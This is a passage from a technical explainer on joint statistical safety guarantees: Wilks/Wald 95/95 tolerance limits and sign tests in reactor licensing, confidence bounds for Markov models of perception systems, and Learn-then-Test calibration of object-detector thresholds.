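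The revised US rule did not make clear whether the high probability applied to each limit or to all limits together. Mendizábal Sanz considers the joint reading safer for a regulator, because a joint 95/95 statement implies the separate ones, but not the other way around.

### Three ways to reach a joint 95/95 statement

The first way is Bonferroni splitting, as in the basic rule. With three outputs, each needs a limit that covers 98.33% of outcomes at 98.33% confidence. Wilks's formula then requires

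N ≥ ln(0.05/3) / ln(1 − 0.05/3) = 243.6,

or 244 runs. If one code computes all three outputs, the same 244 runs serve for each. The number is 146 for two outputs and 1,058 for ten, and nearly all of the increase comes from splitting ε. The advantage is that separate teams can compute the limits with different codes.

A joint tolerance region needs fewer runs. It is a set of limits, one per output, that together cover 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. Abraham Wald extended Wilks's method in this way in 1943. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the first limit and sets that run aside, then takes the highest local oxidation among the remaining runs and sets that run aside too, and finally takes the highest total oxidation among those left. The runs that remain after the first step are a random sample of the outcomes below the first limit, so Wilks's argument applies to them again.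 Multiplying the shares that survive each step gives the confidence for p outputs:

β = 1 − Σ C(N, j) (1 − γ)ʲ γᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

The sum is the probability that fewer than p of the N runs fall in a given worst 5% of outcomes. For one output this is Wilks's formula. Two outputs need 93 runs and three need 124, the same numbers as when the second- or third-largest value of a single output is used as its limit, because each extra output uses one more extreme run. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, credits Guba, Makai and Pál with the general framework that brought these formulas into reactor safety in 2003.

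An analyst can also use the largest value of each output over all 124 runs, without setting any runs aside. These limits are never lower than Wald's, so they are still valid, but they are loose if one severe accident produces the largest values of several outputs. This is likely in practice. Shockling found a correlation of 0.72 between peak temperature and local oxidation in 2,725 accident simulations.

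The sign test, which Pál and Makai recommend, needs only 59 runs. It requires limits fixed in advance and records whether every output of a run stayed within its limit. Each run is therefore a single pass or fail, however many outputs there are and however strongly they depend on one another. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. If all 59 runs pass, the probability of breaking at least one limit is at most 5% with 95% confidence.

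| Method for three outputs | Runs needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting ε and δ | 244 | A computed limit for each output, even from different codes |
| Joint tolerance region | 124 | Three computed limits that hold together |
| Counting the joint event | 59 | A verdict on limits fixed in advance |

The first two methods use more runs than necessary when an applicant only has to show that the legal limits hold. Counting joint events bounds the violation probability at 2.4% after 124 clean runs and at 1.2% after 244. The ratio of 244 to 59 is 4.1, the same factor that Buehler's construction saved for three separately tested modules, because joint counting and Buehler's construction both avoid splitting ε and δ.

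The sign test has the disadvantage of producing no new limit. An operator may want to know how hot the cladding is likely to get, or the regulator may later lower the limit. A tolerance region covers both cases without further runs. Mendizábal Sanz describes a compromise in which the analyst divides every output of a run by its limit and keeps only the largest ratio. Wilks's formula then applies to this one number, and 59 runs are enough for any number of outputs. If the largest ratio in 59 runs is 0.87, the analyst can claim at 95/95 that all outputs simultaneously stay below 87% of their limits. The bound for oxidation is then 87% of its limit even if oxidation never rose above 30%, so the region can be much too wide for some outputs.

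The sign test needs more runs if some fail, 93 for one failure and 124 for two. The acceptance table in Pál and Makai's 2005 paper uses a normal approximation and is too lenient here. It allows two failures in 110 runs, where the exact confidence is only 92%.

### Thousands of fuel rods, one joint event

The saving is greatest when there are many ways to fail. German analysts normally apply the temperature criterion to one simulated fuel rod with a pessimistic power profile. After a debate about whether this rod is the hottest, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission suggested that analysts consider all of the roughly 2,000 to 3,000 high-power rods. Bonferroni splitting over 2,000 rods would take about 424,000 runs. Kloos and Pointner show that 59 are enough, because the analyst needs only the highest temperature among all the rods in each run.

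Each run must then calculate the temperature of each of those rods, and even 59 such runs took too much computing time. The commission therefore proposed a weaker criterion that allows at most one rod to exceed 1,200 °C. To meet it, Kloos and Pointner need only nine runs in which no rod exceeds the limit. Nine such runs show with 95% confidence that at least 70% of accidents leave every rod below the limit. If rods overheat independently, a 70% chance that none does implies a 95% chance that at most one does.

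The step from 70% to 95% depends on that independence, which is doubtful because all the rods in a run share the same plant conditions and many of the same model parameters. If rods tend to overheat together, most accidents with one overheated rod will have several, and the nine runs support little more than the 70%. The 59-run count does not depend on any assumption about how the rods' failures overlap.

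The same argument applies to any system whose parts run together. If the three driver-assistance modules complete 1,000 clean runs as one assembled system, the bound is 0.30% however strongly their violations coincide, whereas separate tests on the same recorded trips gave a bound of 0.90%.

### Does a higher maximum on repetition refute the method?

Pál and Makai proposed the sign test partly because they distrusted the 95/95 method. To test that method, they replaced the accident code with random numbers from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The true 95th percentile was 27.73. A first sample of 58 values had a maximum of about 45. They drew 1,000 more samples of 58, whose maxima ranged from 22.62 to 132.27. The maximum exceeded the true percentile in 949 of these samples, almost exactly the number the formula gives, but in 224 it also exceeded the first sample's maximum.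 Pál and Makai ask whether this is "the intended outcome" of the method and call for a larger safety margin.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, repeated the exercise with samples of 59 and found 234 maxima above the first. They also object more generally that, before anyone draws a sample, a second analysis with the same sample size has an even chance of giving a higher limit than the first. They concede that this is "not surprising", since it holds for any continuous distribution, but still conclude that the method is not repeatable.

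The simulation is consistent with the 95/95 method, which guarantees that the maximum lies above the true 95th percentile in 95% of campaigns. Here it did so in 949 of 1,000. The method does not guarantee that a later campaign will give no higher maximum. If a first campaign gives 45 and a second gives 60, the first limit is still correct, because 45 is above the true 95th percentile of 27.73. The limit was wrong only in the 51 campaigns whose maximum fell below 27.73. An analyst who had drawn one of those samples would have had no way of knowing, because the confidence level describes the procedure and not any one limit.

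The sign test would not remove the problem either. For a single output with a fixed limit, 59 runs pass the sign test exactly when their maximum is below the limit, so the two methods always give the same verdict, and a repeat could overturn it. The good argument for the sign test is that it can handle several outputs. Pál and Makai also object that the same 59 runs support 98% coverage at 70% confidence as well as 95/95. Every two-layer guarantee has this property, so regulators fix the pair of numbers beforehand.

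However, random limits create a practical risk, because an applicant whose first sample gives an unacceptable temperature could draw another. The lower of two limits from 59 runs each is too low in 9.5% of cases, and the lowest of ten in 39%. Mendizábal Sanz says that trying another sample invalidates the analysis. He recommends that the regulator either set the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, or verify that it came from an automatic process outside the analyst's control.

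### How far the limit overshoots

The 59-run limit is usually well above the 95th percentile it is meant to cover. On average, one outcome in 60 lies above the largest of 59, so the limit sits near the 98th percentile. Shockling measured this excess in degrees by treating the 2,725 accident simulations as the whole population, for which the true 95th percentile of peak temperature was 1,771 °F. He then drew 10,000 random samples of each size and computed the 95/95 limit from each.

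| Runs | Value used as the limit | Average limit | Standard deviation of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Largest | 1,921 °F | 101 °F |
| 124 | Third-largest | 1,859 °F | 62 °F |
| 181 | Fifth-largest | 1,839 °F | 46 °F |

The average overshoot falls from 150 °F to about 70 °F. About 5% of the limits are too low at every sample size, as they should be, but with more runs they miss by less. Shockling concludes that larger samples benefit both the regulator, who faces less severe underestimates, and the operator, who avoids overestimates that could needlessly restrict the plant. In over 10% of his analyses, though, the limit rose when the sample grew.

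Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found the same pattern with a normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The 59-run limit averaged 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, and the 153-run limit averaged 1.99. They recommended 153 runs for future safety analyses with a code at the Idaho National Laboratory.

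None of these calculations tests whether the code is right. The 95/95 limit applies to the code's predictions, and Shockling notes that analysts deliberately make the code pessimistic to allow for differences between it and a real plant. In his simulations, random code errors with a standard deviation of 80 °F raised the actual confidence of the 59-run limit to 96.9%, because they spread the predictions out. A code that consistently predicted temperatures too low would lower the confidence, and running it more often would not reveal the fault.

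According to Mendizábal Sanz, Wilks's method and Wald's extension are still the most widely used in reactor licensing, and 95/95 remains the standard level. A 5% chance of exceeding a limit would be high for a complete safety case, but he explains that regulators accept it because there are other margins. The accident they prescribe is meant to be at least as severe as any other in its category, they set the legal limits well below the point where damage begins, and even the realistic codes contain some pessimistic assumptions.

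## Markov models whose transition probabilities are estimated

Reactor analysts run their whole accident model and count the runs that break a limit. A team that can describe step by step how its system behaves can instead calculate the violation probability from that description and use tests only to estimate the numbers it does not know. The description is often a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other. The next move depends only on the current state.

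Suppose the detector in the driver-assistance system looks for the car ahead in a new camera image at every step. After one missed detection, the system can use the car's last known position, but two misses in a row violate its guarantee. A Markov chain for one trip has four states.

- Tracking: the detector found the car in the last image. The trip ends with probability 1%. Otherwise the detector gets a new image and misses the car with probability p.
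- Lost: the detector has just missed the car. It misses again in the next image with probability q, and otherwise the system returns to tracking.
- Violation and trip end: the chain stops.

The team knows the 1% from trip records, which corresponds to about 99 images per trip. It has to estimate p and q from tests. q is probably larger than p, because glare that hid the car in one image may still be there in the next.

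### From test counts to a system bound

Radu Calinescu and co-authors developed formal verification with confidence intervals, a method for Markov models whose transition probabilities are estimated. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's three stages.

The first computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability. Suppose the detector misses the car in 10 of 1,000 images that follow a detection, and in 10 of 200 images that follow a miss. Clopper–Pearson bounds, each at 97.5% confidence, give p ≤ 1.83% and q ≤ 9.00%.

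The second stage derives a formula for the system property. A program called a parametric model checker does this by treating the unknown probabilities as symbols. The example is small enough to do by hand. Let F be the probability that a trip in the tracking state ends in violation. If the trip continues, two misses in a row cause a violation with probability pq, and in every other case the system is soon back in tracking. So

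F = 0.99 · [pq + (1 − pq)F], which gives F = 99pq / (1 + 99pq).

The formula uses the same symbol wherever the same component appears. In a web shop that Alasmari and colleagues study, one new authentication component handles both login and logout, so both steps share a single unknown probability.

The third stage finds the largest and smallest values of the formula over all combinations of parameter values that the intervals allow. These combinations form a rectangle when there are two parameters and a box when there are more. Here F increases with both p and q, so its largest value, 14.0%, occurs when both are at their upper bounds. Using the observed miss rates of 1% and 5% instead would give 4.7%. In larger models the formula may rise with some parameters and fall with others, so software has to search the box.

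The confidence levels combine as in the basic rule. The true F is at most 14.0% whenever both parameter bounds are correct, so the system claim has 95% confidence. The violation probabilities are not added, because the formula already accounts for the fact that two misses must coincide.

The team pays for confidence once per parameter, however often the system uses it. Suppose that a single miss were already a violation, and that the detector had no misses in 1,000 images. Then p is at most 0.299% at 95% confidence, and over a trip of 100 images the violation probability is at most

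1 − (1 − 0.00299)¹⁰⁰ = 25.9%,

still at 95% confidence. This is the same bound that ten clean trips out of ten would give, since the 1,000 images make up ten imaginary trips. Repeated use therefore raises ε but leaves δ alone.

### Replacing a neural network with a table

A team can treat a neural network in the same way, without looking inside it. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates from 11,108 labelled images. For example, heading has three classes, and when the true class was 2, the network reported class 0 in 744 of 1,972 images, so this error has probability 37.7% in the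 Markov chain. From the counts, FACT, a tool that implements Calinescu's method, calculated a confidence interval for the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

The intervals matter most for errors that were never observed. The network never reported class 2 in 2,101 images of class 1, so a chain built from observed rates assigns this error a probability of zero. The bootstrap had the same problem with components that never failed. A Clopper–Pearson bound allows the error a probability of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence.

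The intervals do not cover mistakes in the structure of the chain, and more images would narrow them without correcting such mistakes. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from conditions that stay the same, and for simplicity they model the errors in position and heading as independent. The chain also draws a fresh error at every step, although poor light may affect many images in a row. In the detector example, an engineer who ignored this dependence between steps and used the overall miss rate of about 1.04% for both p and q would estimate a violation probability of 1.1% instead of 4.7%.

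The method also extends to systems that need several linked models. One example is the dressing robot in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025), where a model of a perception classifier supplies probabilities to a model of the dressing task.

### The price of a thousand parameters

A realistic model may have thousands of unknown probabilities, and the claim requires all their intervals to be correct at once. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the standard approach, which divides δ equally among all the transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. For a given number of samples, the width of each interval is proportional to the square root of ln(2/δ′), where δ′ is each transition's share of δ.

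For one parameter and δ = 0.05, the logarithm ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or 3.69. If 1,000 parameters split this δ equally, each gets 0.00005 and the logarithm becomes ln 40,000, or 10.6. The interval widens by the square root of 10.6/3.69, which is 1.7. For a million parameters, the factor is only 2.2.

Sharing δ among many parameters loosens the bound somewhat more for errors that testers never observed. After a clean campaign, the Clopper–Pearson bound is proportional to ln(1/δ) rather than its square root, so sharing δ among 1,000 parameters raises the bound by a factor of 3.3. Every state with unknown probabilities also needs its own sample, so the total number of tests grows with the size of the model even though the bounds loosen only slowly as δ is divided further.

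### Why the result is loose

Most of the looseness in the 14.0% bound comes from using the corner of the box, which assumes that the tests were unlucky for both p and q. The same was true of the cube in the series system.

For independent samples, a common large-sample approximation lets the two errors partly cancel and gives a 95% bound of 9.3%. The approximation has no guarantee with only ten misses in each sample, but it indicates how much the corner adds. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer trips, using the same test data.

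| Average images per trip | Observed miss rates | Large-sample approximation | Corner of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.45% | 0.92% | 1.46% |
| 99 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 14.0% |
| 999 | 33% | 51% | 62% |

The gap between the results at the observed rates and at the corner grows with the number of steps, from one percentage point for short trips to nine for medium trips and 29 for long ones.

More parameters also make the corner less plausible. If a system's violation probability depends about equally on k parameters with independent test samples, random errors partly cancel and the real uncertainty grows roughly with √k. The corner adds all k errors in the same direction, so with 100 parameters it gives an interval about ten times too wide, before the split of δ widens it further. Buehler's construction would avoid the box in principle, but it is already difficult to compute for a handful of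 components.

### Spending new tests where they help most

If the interval is too wide to decide whether the system meets its limit, the team has to collect more data. Testing every component equally wastes effort on parameters that hardly affect the result. Alasmari and colleagues' tool, VERACITY, divides the testing effort according to the formula from the second stage.

After each round of testing, VERACITY recomputes the interval for every system requirement. It stops when all the intervals lie on the safe side of their limits, or when one lies entirely on the wrong side. Otherwise it divides the next round's budget among the components in proportion to a score, and each component's number of new tests is its share divided by its cost per test. The score is the product of two factors. The first is the sensitivity of the system property to the component's parameters, computed as the sum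 of the absolute partial derivatives of the formula. The second is larger for requirements that are far from being decided, meaning that the interval is wide and the limit is near its middle. If one requirement seems likely to fail, VERACITY concentrates on it, because a single failure is enough to show that the system does not meet its requirements.

The main test case was a home-care system that sends a patient's vital signs to an analysis service and can call a pharmacy or an alarm service. One of its three requirements was that the probability of an alarm failure ever occurring be below 0.26. Alasmari and colleagues simulated the tests using known success rates. VERACITY confirmed all three requirements for a testing cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 when they split each round's budget equally.

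They then repeated the comparison for many random combinations of success rates and limits, with different testing costs per component. The table shows how much more the equal split cost than VERACITY in the median scenario.

| Confidence level | Home-care system (33 scenarios) | Web shop (30 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 16% |
| 95% | 42% | 26% |
| 99% | 335% | 38% |

The equal split was cheaper in a few scenarios, usually by a modest amount.

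The score leaves out the uncertainty of each parameter, so it can allocate new data poorly. In the detector example, the violation probability is five times as sensitive to p as to q, so VERACITY would allocate 500 of 600 further images to p and 100 to q. If the miss rates stayed the same, this would lower the bound from 14.0% to 11.7%. Allocating all 600 to q would lower it to 10.9%, because q has been estimated from far fewer images and its interval has more room to shrink. Alasmari and colleagues plan to add this uncertainty to the score.

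A more serious concern is VERACITY's stopping rule, which recomputes the intervals at the full confidence level after every round and stops at the first decisive result. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, explain why a tester cannot recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. The width of the interval depends on the same data as the estimate, so the procedure tends to stop on particular kinds of samples, and the final interval can be wrong more often than stated. In the home-care example, a budget of 150,000 in rounds of 5,000 gives VERACITY 30 chances to stop. Its conservative intervals may compensate for this, but the method does not guarantee the stated confidence. A union bound over the rounds would fix the problem. Dividing δ by 30, in addition to the split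 over the three services, would widen Hoeffding intervals by a factor of only about 1.3.

Budde and colleagues recommend using part of δ for a small first sample, whose rough estimate determines the size of the main sample. In their survey, ten programs let the user choose the precision of a probability estimate and then determined the number of runs automatically. Only two of these used a method with a valid guarantee by default.

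### Tighter intervals and fewer parameters

Budde and colleagues study programs that simulate a complete system and count how often an event occurs. The reactor analysts used the same approach, which needs no split of δ. To estimate the event's probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701. The number of runs does not depend on how many states the system has. Learning a model is therefore worthwhile mainly when the team can't run the complete system or wants to reuse the estimates for other designs and requirements.

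Meggendorfer and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the number of samples needed when a team does learn a model. They compared each change with the standard approach on a set of benchmark models. The table gives the factor by which each change reduced the number of samples.

| Change | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Estimating only one probability in states with two outcomes | 1.05 | 1.09 |
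| Multiplying confidence levels across states instead of adding the δs | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging chains of states | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All general improvements together | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Also ignoring transitions that cannot affect the requirement | 91 | 1,579 |

The combined rows use the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, which saved slightly more than Clopper–Pearson on average. Meggendorfer and colleagues list it as valid, but Budde and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later warned that its coverage can fall short at high confidence levels when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the safer choice for rare failures.

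As in the running example, multiplying the confidence levels gains almost nothing. The large gains come from estimating fewer parameters. Some transitions need no share of δ because their probabilities don't affect whether the requirement is met, such as those that follow a state from which every path leads to the goal.

Merging helps because it removes a dimension from the box. In the detector example, the system can only reach the lost state from the tracking state, so the team can estimate the probability of two misses in a row directly. Suppose the detector processes 20,000 images from the tracking state, misses the car in 200 of them, and misses it again in 10 of the 200 images that follow. Separate bounds on p and q, each at 97.5% confidence, give a system bound of 9.3%. A single 95% bound on the probability of a double miss, which occurred in 10 of 20,000 cases, gives a system bound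 of 7.7%.

Meggendorfer and colleagues also tested nine models, each with a specific requirement. They ran the standard approach on a fixed data set, then looked for the smallest part of that data from which their improved version could achieve the same precision. The improved version needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, and at least ten times fewer in six of the nine cases. The standard approach did very badly on some models. For one wireless-network protocol with a deadline, almost 2.5 million samples gave a precision of only 0.91, which is nearly uninformative for a probability that must lie between 0 and 1. The improved version reached the same precision with about 179,000 samples.

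### Checking the model against the place of use

All of these bounds apply to the conditions in which the team collected its data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines a confidence statement about a perception model with a check of that model against data from the environment where the system will operate.

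One method divides the possible positions of a vehicle into tiles and collects perception estimates in each. Clopper–Pearson intervals bound the probability of each possible estimate in a tile. The controller and the vehicle's motion are known, but one action can lead to several next tiles because a tile contains many positions. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process. A model checker finds the worst case by choosing the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and the least favourable next tile at every step. This again gives a two-layer guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α over the training data, the vehicle meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.

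This confidence requires all the intervals in the model to be correct together. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within one state, but not among the states. In one of the two experiments, a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, there are 11 possible estimates and 1,008 states. The union bound would require dividing α by 1,008 as well, which would widen Hoeffding intervals by a factor of only about 1.5. Without this correction, the stated 1 − α does not follow for the whole model.

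Peper and colleagues use a Bayesian method to check the model in a new environment. For each state, they start from a uniform prior over the perception probabilities, update it with data from the new environment, and compute the posterior probability that the true values lie inside the model's intervals. They call this probability the conformance confidence, 1 − γ, and use its median over all states as the value for the whole system.

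In the other experiment, a simulated agent steered towards a waypoint that it could locate only with random error. Four data sets from the original environment gave conformance values between 0.65 and 0.78, while ten from environments with a systematic error in the estimates all gave zero, so the check separated the two groups. However, the systematic errors were large, and the agent's success rate dropped to 50.5% in the mildest case and 2.5% in the worst. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model, so the experiment does not show how the check handles moderate changes.

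The median is useful for detecting a changed environment, but it is not a confidence level for the safety claim, which relies on all states conforming. The posteriors for different states are independent, so the probability that all states conform is the product of the individual probabilities. If each of the agent's 576 states had a 99% probability of conforming, the product would be 0.3%. The median can also stay high when a third of the states do not conform, including those next to an obstacle. Peper and colleagues chose it because states with little data made the minimum too low to be informative.

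The safety bounds were loose. For the agent in its original environment, the model guaranteed a success probability of at least 58%, but every trial succeeded, and a 99% confidence interval for the success rate began at 99.5%. Much of this gap may come from the tiles. In a separate comparison, reducing their side length from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the certified probability from 3.6% to 99.98%. But smaller tiles produce a larger model to check, with more states that each need their own data. The hill-climbing car needed about 23,000 transitions with only two state variables. Peper and colleagues certified it at 99.9% from two starting points, both close to the goal and moving near top speed. They name the size of the models as the method's most obvious limitation.

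## An object detector certified for several properties together

In the Markov models, the detector was fixed, and the team only had to measure how often it missed the car. In practice, a team can still adjust a detector after training. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score and a probability for each possible label. The team then sets thresholds that determine which boxes to keep, how much to enlarge them and which labels to report. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections. A single setting of the thresholds has to meet the requirements for finding, locating and labeling objects.

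If a team tries many settings on the same images and keeps the one with the fewest errors, part of that setting's good result may be luck. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that ordinary tuning carries this risk, especially when data are scarce. They build on the method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021).

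### Testing a grid of settings

Learn then Test leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a calibration set to decide which settings are acceptable. It has three steps.

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate settings. With several thresholds, the list is a grid of combinations.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least this good if the setting were in fact too risky.
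3. Accept the settings whose p-values are small enough, after a correction for the number of settings tested.

With confidence 1 − δ, every accepted setting meets its limit, which is a two-layer guarantee. Because the guarantee covers all accepted settings at once, the team can use the same data to choose among them. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

Suppose the limit on the violation probability is 1%, δ is 5%, and the calibration set has 1,000 images. A setting with a violation probability of exactly 1% would produce four or fewer violations with probability 2.9%, and five or fewer with probability 6.6%, so a team that tests one setting, chosen in advance, can accept it with up to four violations. If the team tests 100 settings with Bonferroni splitting, each p-value must be at most 0.05%, which allows at most one violation. With 6,250 settings, the team cannot accept even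 a setting with no violations, because its p-value of 0.0043% is above the threshold of 0.0008%.

Fixed sequence testing avoids this penalty when the team can order the settings in advance, for example from the most cautious to the least. The team tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. It can accept a setting that is too risky only if it accepts the first such setting in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, the team could again allow four violations at every setting it reaches. Any order chosen in advance is valid, but with a poor one the procedure may stop before it reaches any useful settings.

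The method also works for requirements that can be met to different degrees, such as how well a box overlaps the object. Each image then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the limit applies to the risk, which is the average loss over new images. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the risk is the violation probability.

### The largest p-value

A detector with three requirements has a limit for each one. A setting is unacceptable if any property misses its target, so the null hypothesis is that at least one does. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each property and use the largest as the p-value of the setting.

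In the example with 1,000 images and a limit of 1% for each property, suppose a setting produces two violations in finding objects, four in locating them and three in labelling them. The p-values are 0.27%, 2.9% and 1.0%. The largest is 2.9%, so a team testing only this setting can accept it at δ = 5%. If the team had divided δ equally among the three properties, each p-value would have needed to be at most 1.67%, and the setting would have failed.

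Suppose the setting is unacceptable because some property, say location, misses its target. The setting is accepted only if the largest p-value is below δ, which requires the p-value for location to be below δ too. Because location misses its target, this happens with probability at most δ.

The correction over the grid is still necessary because every extra setting adds a chance of accepting something unsafe, whereas an extra property makes acceptance harder. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) similarly explains that when all the tests must succeed, a researcher has only one opportunity to wrongly reject the combined hypothesis. For companies that test product changes, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) requires a stricter level for each test to claim that at least one metric has improved, but not to claim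 that no metric has become unacceptably worse.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed it for deciding whether to accept a manufacturer's product. His example is upholstery fabric, for which an industry standard set nine requirements, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Some of the measurements are counts, others are continuous, and some are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to specify. Testing each requirement separately at level δ needs no such model, because the proof holds however the measurements depend on one another.

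Berger also showed that under mild conditions the chance of wrongly accepting a product can get as close to δ as one likes. This happens when the product narrowly fails one requirement and meets all the others by a wide margin, so the result depends almost entirely on one test. If the product fails several requirements, wrong acceptance is usually much less likely.

### Modules with limits fixed in advance

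The same argument applies to a system built from modules. Before seeing any test data, the team fixes a limit εᵢ for each module so that the limits add up to the system's limit ε. It tests every module at level δ and certifies the system only if all of them pass. If the modules' true violation probabilities add up to more than ε, at least one module exceeds its limit. The team then issues a false certificate only if that module passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ.

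With three modules, ε = δ = 5% and equal limits, each module must show a violation probability of at most 1.67%. Without any failures, this takes

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05/3) = 178.2,

or 179 runs per module, compared with 244 when the team also splits δ and 59 when it counts joint events in whole-system runs. The saving from 244 to 179 is a factor of 1.36, roughly what splitting δ cost in the basic rule. The factor of three for splitting ε remains.

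In the running example, the basic rule gave a system bound of 0.90% with only 85% confidence. If the team had fixed a limit of 0.30% for each module beforehand, the same 3,000 clean runs would certify the 0.90% bound with 95% confidence. Buehler's construction for series systems also gave this result when the modules shared their test trips, but with fixed limits the team doesn't have to rank outcomes or search for the worst case.

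The drawback is that the team gets either the claim it planned or nothing. One violation in the perception module's 1,000 runs would raise its p-value at the 0.30% limit to 20%, and the team could not certify the system. A good system can also fail: if each module has a true violation probability of 0.1% and the test samples are independent, all three complete 179 runs without a violation only 58% of the time. A plan with 283 runs per module and at most one violation in each gives the same guarantee, and the same system would pass about 90% of the time. The team has to choose between these plans before testing.

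### When the limits come from the data

Teams often prefer to test first and report whatever limit each module achieved. The proof then no longer holds, because it relies on the same module's limit being too low in every campaign. If the team computes the limits from the data, perception's limit may be too low in one campaign and planning's in another. Each limit is too low in up to 5% of campaigns, so at least one of the three may be too low in up to 15%.

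When one module's limit is too low, the sum of the three can still be high enough, because the other two limits often exceed their true values by enough to cover the shortfall. This is common with Clopper–Pearson bounds, but the confidence levels alone don't guarantee it. For example, a method that reports a module's exact violation probability in 95% of campaigns and zero in the rest gives a valid 95% bound for that module. For three modules with independent test samples, the sum of these bounds is too low in 14% of campaigns. To guarantee the sum for any valid method, the team has to split δ among the modules.

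As an exception, the team can fix only the proportions between the limits and compute their size from the data at the full δ. With equal proportions, the system bound is three times the largest of the three module bounds. This is too low only if that largest bound is below the violation probability of the worst module. The worst module's own bound must then also be too low, which happens in at most 5% of campaigns. The worst module is the same in every campaign, so the earlier proof still applies.

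For three modules with 1,000 clean runs each, this method gives 0.90% at 95% confidence, compared with 1.23% when the team splits δ. But when the tests found 2, 0 and 1 violations, it gives 3 × 0.628%, or 1.88%, which is slightly worse than the 1.78% from splitting. The method treats every module as if it had as many violations as the worst one, so it works best when the modules perform about equally well.

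A team that wants to report successes for individual modules also has to plan to test each one at δ/3. Suppose all three modules are slightly too risky, with violation probabilities just above their limits of 1.67%. Each passes a test that requires 179 clean runs about 4.9% of the time. If the samples are independent and the team certifies the system only when all three pass, it issues a false certificate about once in 8,000 campaigns. If it instead reports whichever modules passed, it makes at least one false statement in 14% of campaigns.

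### Three properties of one detector

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied Learn then Test to instance segmentation, a form of object detection in which the detector marks the pixels of each object instead of drawing a box. They used MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs with labelled everyday objects, and a pretrained detector from Facebook. Each setting had one threshold for which detections to keep, one for which pixels to include and one for how many labels to report for each object.

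Each threshold mainly affected one of three average losses, although all three could affect every loss.

- Recall: the share of real objects that the detector missed or gave the wrong top label. The limit was 0.5.
- Overlap: one minus the average intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detected and real object divided by the area that they cover together. The limit was 0.5.
- Coverage: the share of reported objects whose label set did not contain the true class. The limit was 0.75. The figure captions give 0.25, presumably the corresponding success rate.

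The second and third losses counted a detection that matched no real object as a full error. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue that this makes the limits stricter than they look. Even so, a detector that meets them may miss half of the objects, so the experiment demonstrates the statistical method but does not show that the detector is safe to use.

The grid had 50 values for the first threshold, 5 for the second and 25 for the third, or 6,250 settings. With δ = 10% and Bonferroni splitting, a setting passed if its largest p-value was at most 0.0016%. The researchers randomly divided 5,000 images into 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for checking the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. They report that the method controlled all three risks. Coverage came close to its limit, while recall and overlap stayed well within theirs, because the researchers chose among the accepted settings first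 for the smallest label sets and only then for good recall and overlap.

Using the largest p-value instead of dividing δ among the three properties made very little difference in this experiment. With 3,000 images and a limit of 50%, one setting fixed in advance passes if its measured loss is at most about 48.3%. Correcting for 6,250 settings lowers this to 46.0%. Also dividing δ among the three properties would lower it only to 45.8%, because the bound depends on the logarithm of δ. The main benefit for a detector is that each property keeps its own limit while the team searches all the thresholds together.

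The researchers also found a more efficient way to test the grid. Combinations of three thresholds have no natural order, so they used part of the calibration data to find a promising path through the grid, then used the rest for fixed sequence testing along that path. In another experiment, an image classifier had one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for the size of its label sets. A more elaborate version of sequential testing broke a limit in 10% of random splits when δ was 10%, which is the most the guarantee allows.

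*Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) uses the same combined hypothesis for a system that locates several sound sources at once.

### Calibrating the stages in order

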